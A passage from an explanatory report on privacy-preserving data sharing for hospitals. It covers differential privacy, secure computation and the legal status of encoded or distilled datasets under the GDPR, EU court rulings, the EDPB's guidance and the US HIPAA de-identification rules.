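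Public pretraining has its own privacy problem, because the guarantee covers only the private records and the "public" images may include people who never agreed to this use. Mokhtari and colleagues note that legal or ethical reasons may rule out large uncurated collections, and they recommend reporting results separately for each kind of public data.

Companies use private training despite its drawbacks. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Google and Meta have both used DP-SGD in their services, and Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy.

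A hospital that has to share data instead of a model loses more accuracy. At ε = 1, the best distilled set in the earlier table trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to 55.9% accuracy, even with the help of a pretrained generator. Training a classifier privately on the original data, after pretraining on ImageNet, gives 94.7%. The networks differ, so privacy does not account for the whole gap, but an owner who needs only one finished model has good reason to train it privately and not share the data.

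### Computing on hidden data

Secure computation solves a different problem. It hides the participants' inputs from one another but needs no noise, so it costs no accuracy.

Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a disease, and the first has 37. It splits this into three numbers, called shares, that add up to 37, such as 512, −803 and 328. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. The other two hospitals do the same with their counts. Each hospital then adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to the true total. A real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the count. Training a network this way takes a very large number of exchanges. With homomorphic encryption, one server can do the work on encrypted data instead, but this takes a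 lot of computing time.

Neither technique changes the result, so two of the three hospitals can still pool their own counts and subtract them from the total to get the third hospital's count, even if the protocol works perfectly.

The same applies to a trained model. If secure training follows the same steps as ordinary training, it produces essentially the same model, with the same memorised records. In Zhao and Zhang's tests, a membership attack on an ordinarily trained model found every mislabelled image. Hiding the images during training would not have protected any of them. A model that stays encrypted reveals nothing to the server, but it leaks once someone decrypts it or lets outsiders see its answers.

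Combining secure computation with differential privacy can reduce the noise. Suppose ten hospitals have 100 patients each and want a joint average with ε = 0.5. If each adds its own noise of 0.19 before sharing, the joint average has noise of about 0.06. If they first compute the sum securely, the average covers 1,000 records and needs noise of only 0.019. The protocol has to add that noise before anyone sees the result, and no single hospital must be able to subtract it.

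## When transformed data still count as personal data

An organisation that shares a summary also needs to know whether data protection law covers that summary. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital that shares patients' personal data must have a legal basis, tell patients who receives the data, and meet extra conditions for health data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital has a strong incentive to call a mixed, encoded or distilled dataset anonymous. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether any of these types of dataset is anonymous. The closest guidance comes from rules about averages, synthetic data and trained models.

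### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data are pseudonymous if they can be connected to a person only with additional information, which the owner keeps separately and protects. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with code numbers and lock away the list that matches names to numbers. The records are still personal data for the hospital, because it has the list. Data are anonymous if the people they describe are not, or are no longer, identifiable.

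Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that open the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the data's holder or by another person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for instance because using it would be illegal or take disproportionate effort.

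The cost of an attack therefore matters legally, as InstaHide's designers said it should, but the attack on InstaHide cost less than $20. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed cost in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, released for consultation in July 2026. According to the draft, time and cost would not generally stop anyone from running the known techniques, but they may stop an attacker from obtaining the extra information a technique needs. This second point helps NeuraCrypt more than InstaHide, because the attack on NeuraCrypt needed original X-rays. But the EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which was part of the NeuraCrypt designers' defence. It adds that a contract forbidding re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition.

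### Singling out, linking and inferring

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, set out three questions to ask about supposedly anonymous data, which Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* summarises. The questions are whether someone can isolate one person's record, link records about the same person within one database or across several, or deduce a person's attributes from other values in the data.

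No authority has put these questions to the methods in this report. The attacks described earlier suggest the following answers.

| | Mixed image (InstaHide) | Digest of four patients | Distilled dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Each blend contains two patients, but an attacker who groups the blends can recover one patient's image | Someone who knows three of the patients can subtract them | A set that starts from real scans may contain near-copies; one that starts from noise has no record for any one patient |
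| Linking | Someone with a patient's scan could encode it and look for blends that share it | Someone with a scan and the feature extractor can check whether it fits | A near-copy can be matched to the patient's scan |
| Inferring | The labels on a patient's blends reveal the diagnosis | If the averaged label is 100% pneumonia, all four patients have it | An attacker may detect that a patient was in the data, especially in a very small class |

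Mixing does badly on all three questions. The answers for a digest depend mostly on what the recipient already knows, and the answers for a distilled dataset depend mostly on how the owner made it. A bad answer doesn't by itself make the data personal, because the 2014 opinion then calls for a thorough evaluation of the risk.

The 2026 draft keeps the three questions but defines them more precisely, and some of its examples resemble attacks on summaries. In one, a company publishes the total salary of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives the total for a team of five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. This is the subtraction attack on averages, and the EDPB treats it as a failure on inference for anyone who has access to both figures.

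The draft also covers membership inference. If someone can tell from a dataset that Alex's record was among the originals, and the originals came from a rowing club, the dataset reveals that Alex is a member. AI models and synthetic data can fail in the same way if querying them reveals something new about a particular person.

### Comparing releases with and without one person

Some inferences about a person come from general knowledge. If a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes rarely repay, it can apply this to a customer who was never in those records. The EDPB does not treat such inferences as evidence that a dataset contains personal data. An inference counts as evidence only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the released data in a way that general knowledge cannot explain.

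To check the last condition, the draft suggests making the release twice, once from the full data and once without the person's records. An inference that works equally well on both versions comes from the population, but if it works only on the first, the release relates to that person. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison and limits how much the two versions can differ. The description of the test gives no figure for how similar the results must be, so it does not establish what value of ε would be low enough.

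Two other rules in the draft make an attack's average accuracy a poor measure of anonymity. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. If the owner can't treat the exposed records separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. A coreset contains some people's real records, so it would be hard to defend as anonymous even if everyone else in the data were safe.

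The attacker must also know which guesses to trust. In the draft's example, an attack infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right, and the attacker cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a failure of anonymisation. An attack that confidently identifies a few training-set members may count as one, so the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a better guide to the legal risk than average accuracy.

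### When a trained model is anonymous

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) answered that it is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice. Others may have "absorbed" personal data in their parameters. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, so a summary that looks like noise is not necessarily safe.

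A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts personal data from the model itself, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, including by people who were never supposed to have the model. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more testing than one that only employees can use.

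The opinion lists evidence that authorities can consider, including the choice of training data, the use of techniques such as differential privacy, and tests against membership inference and reconstruction. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The owner also has to document these measures and tests. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the owner has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

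The opinion concerns models, but its reasoning plausibly extends to distilled images, because an owner also makes these by adjusting numbers to fit personal data. If so, an owner who publishes the images would need evidence about the images themselves as well as about a classifier trained on them.

### Data that are personal for the sender but not the recipient

When the encoder is secret, the hospital can still identify every patient because it has the key and the original scans, but the recipient may have neither. The leading judgment on this situation is the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. It concerned the data protection rules for the EU's own institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

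The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether it owed them compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could connect to a name. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

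The EDPS argued for an absolute test, under which pseudonymised data are personal for everyone as long as someone can identify the people in them. The EDPB supported this and warned that otherwise an organisation could take data outside the law's protection just by sending them to a recipient who lacks the key. The recipient could then publish the data or send them abroad without restriction.

In September 2025 the Court chose a relative test, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. It reasoned that Recital 26's assessment of the means likely to be used to identify someone would serve no purpose if data counted as personal whenever a key existed. It also pointed out that an organisation cannot carry out duties such as informing people if it has no way of identifying them. For the comments not to be personal data for Deloitte, it must be unable to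 undo the SRB's safeguards or to identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

The Court responded to the EDPB's warning that the data become personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who may be able to identify the people they describe. The data are then personal both for that transfer and for anything the new holder does with them.

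The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB could identify everyone. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

The judgment helps a hospital most when the hospital sends encoded scans to one independent research institute that has no access to the key or the originals. Even then, the hospital has to tell patients about the institute. The judgment helps much less when a cloud company trains a model for a clinic, which is the arrangement InstaHide and similar schemes were designed for. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that processes data on another organisation's behalf has to assess whether the data are personal from that organisation's position. If the clinic can identify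 the patients, the encoded scans are personal data for the cloud company too.

When the data are published, the relative and absolute tests become nearly equivalent, because anyone may download the encoded scans, including someone who already has a patient's X-ray and can look for its match. The draft also notes that identification tends to become easier over time.

### The dispute since the judgment

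Under a relative test, someone is responsible for knowing what recipients can do. Some participants at an EDPB event said that senders cannot be expected to know the capabilities of everyone who may eventually receive the data, while others replied that the GDPR makes senders accountable (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*). The draft guidelines let cautious owners take a simpler approach, ignoring the differences between recipients and checking whether anyone could identify the people in the data by any method. If no one could, the data are anonymous for everyone, but an owner who takes this approach may end up protecting data that the law would have treated as anonymous.

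In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed text, quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that "cannot identify the natural person to whom the information relates" by means it is reasonably likely to use. Information also would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This goes further than the Court, which has held that data are indirectly personal for an organisation that gives them to someone able to identify the people they relate to.

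The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They said the definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", and that the new wording would probably add to legal uncertainty. By February 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition. The digital-rights group EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries, objected that dropping the definition could undermine the package's aim of simplifying the rules.

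The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB.

### De-identification in the United States

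The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. For hospitals and health insurers, the main rules on sharing patient data come from the 1996 law HIPAA and its Privacy Rule, which gives two ways to de-identify health records.

Under the first route, called safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most parts of addresses, all dates more specific than a year, full-face photographs and any other unique identifying characteristic. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. This route does not require the hospital to test any attack, and a hospital could use it to release ordinary chest X-rays, without mixing or encoding them, if it removed the identifiers. It is less clear how the list applies to embeddings. The brain-scan embeddings described earlier contain no names or dates, but they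 often identified the patient, so they might count as unique identifying characteristics.

The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk of identification is "very small", though the rule sets no numerical limit. The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information, which resembles the European relative test. Expert determination is the more natural route for a digest or distilled dataset, and the expert would have good reason to look at the published attacks. An obvious request would be a membership test, which was missing from the claim that condensed health records achieve "bona fide de-identification".

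Outside health care, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that mislead consumers about privacy. In July 2024 its staff published a post titled *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, which warned companies not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous. A hash function turns an input, such as an email address or phone number, into a fixed-length code. Nobody can run the function backwards, but there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so an attacker can hash them all and look up the code. Even without recovering the phone number, a company can use the code to track someone, because the same number always produces the same code. The post gives the staff's view of the law and is not a binding rule.

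European regulators listed hashing as a form of pseudonymisation in a 2014 opinion, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Personal Data Anonymization and Pseudonymization in the EU* (2015).

A secret encoder is harder to attack in this way, because an outsider without the key cannot encode guesses and compare the results. But if a hospital encodes the same scan twice with the same NeuraCrypt key, it gets the same encoded patches, though possibly in a different order. Anyone who receives both releases could tell that they include the same scan, much as a company can recognise a customer from a hashed phone number.
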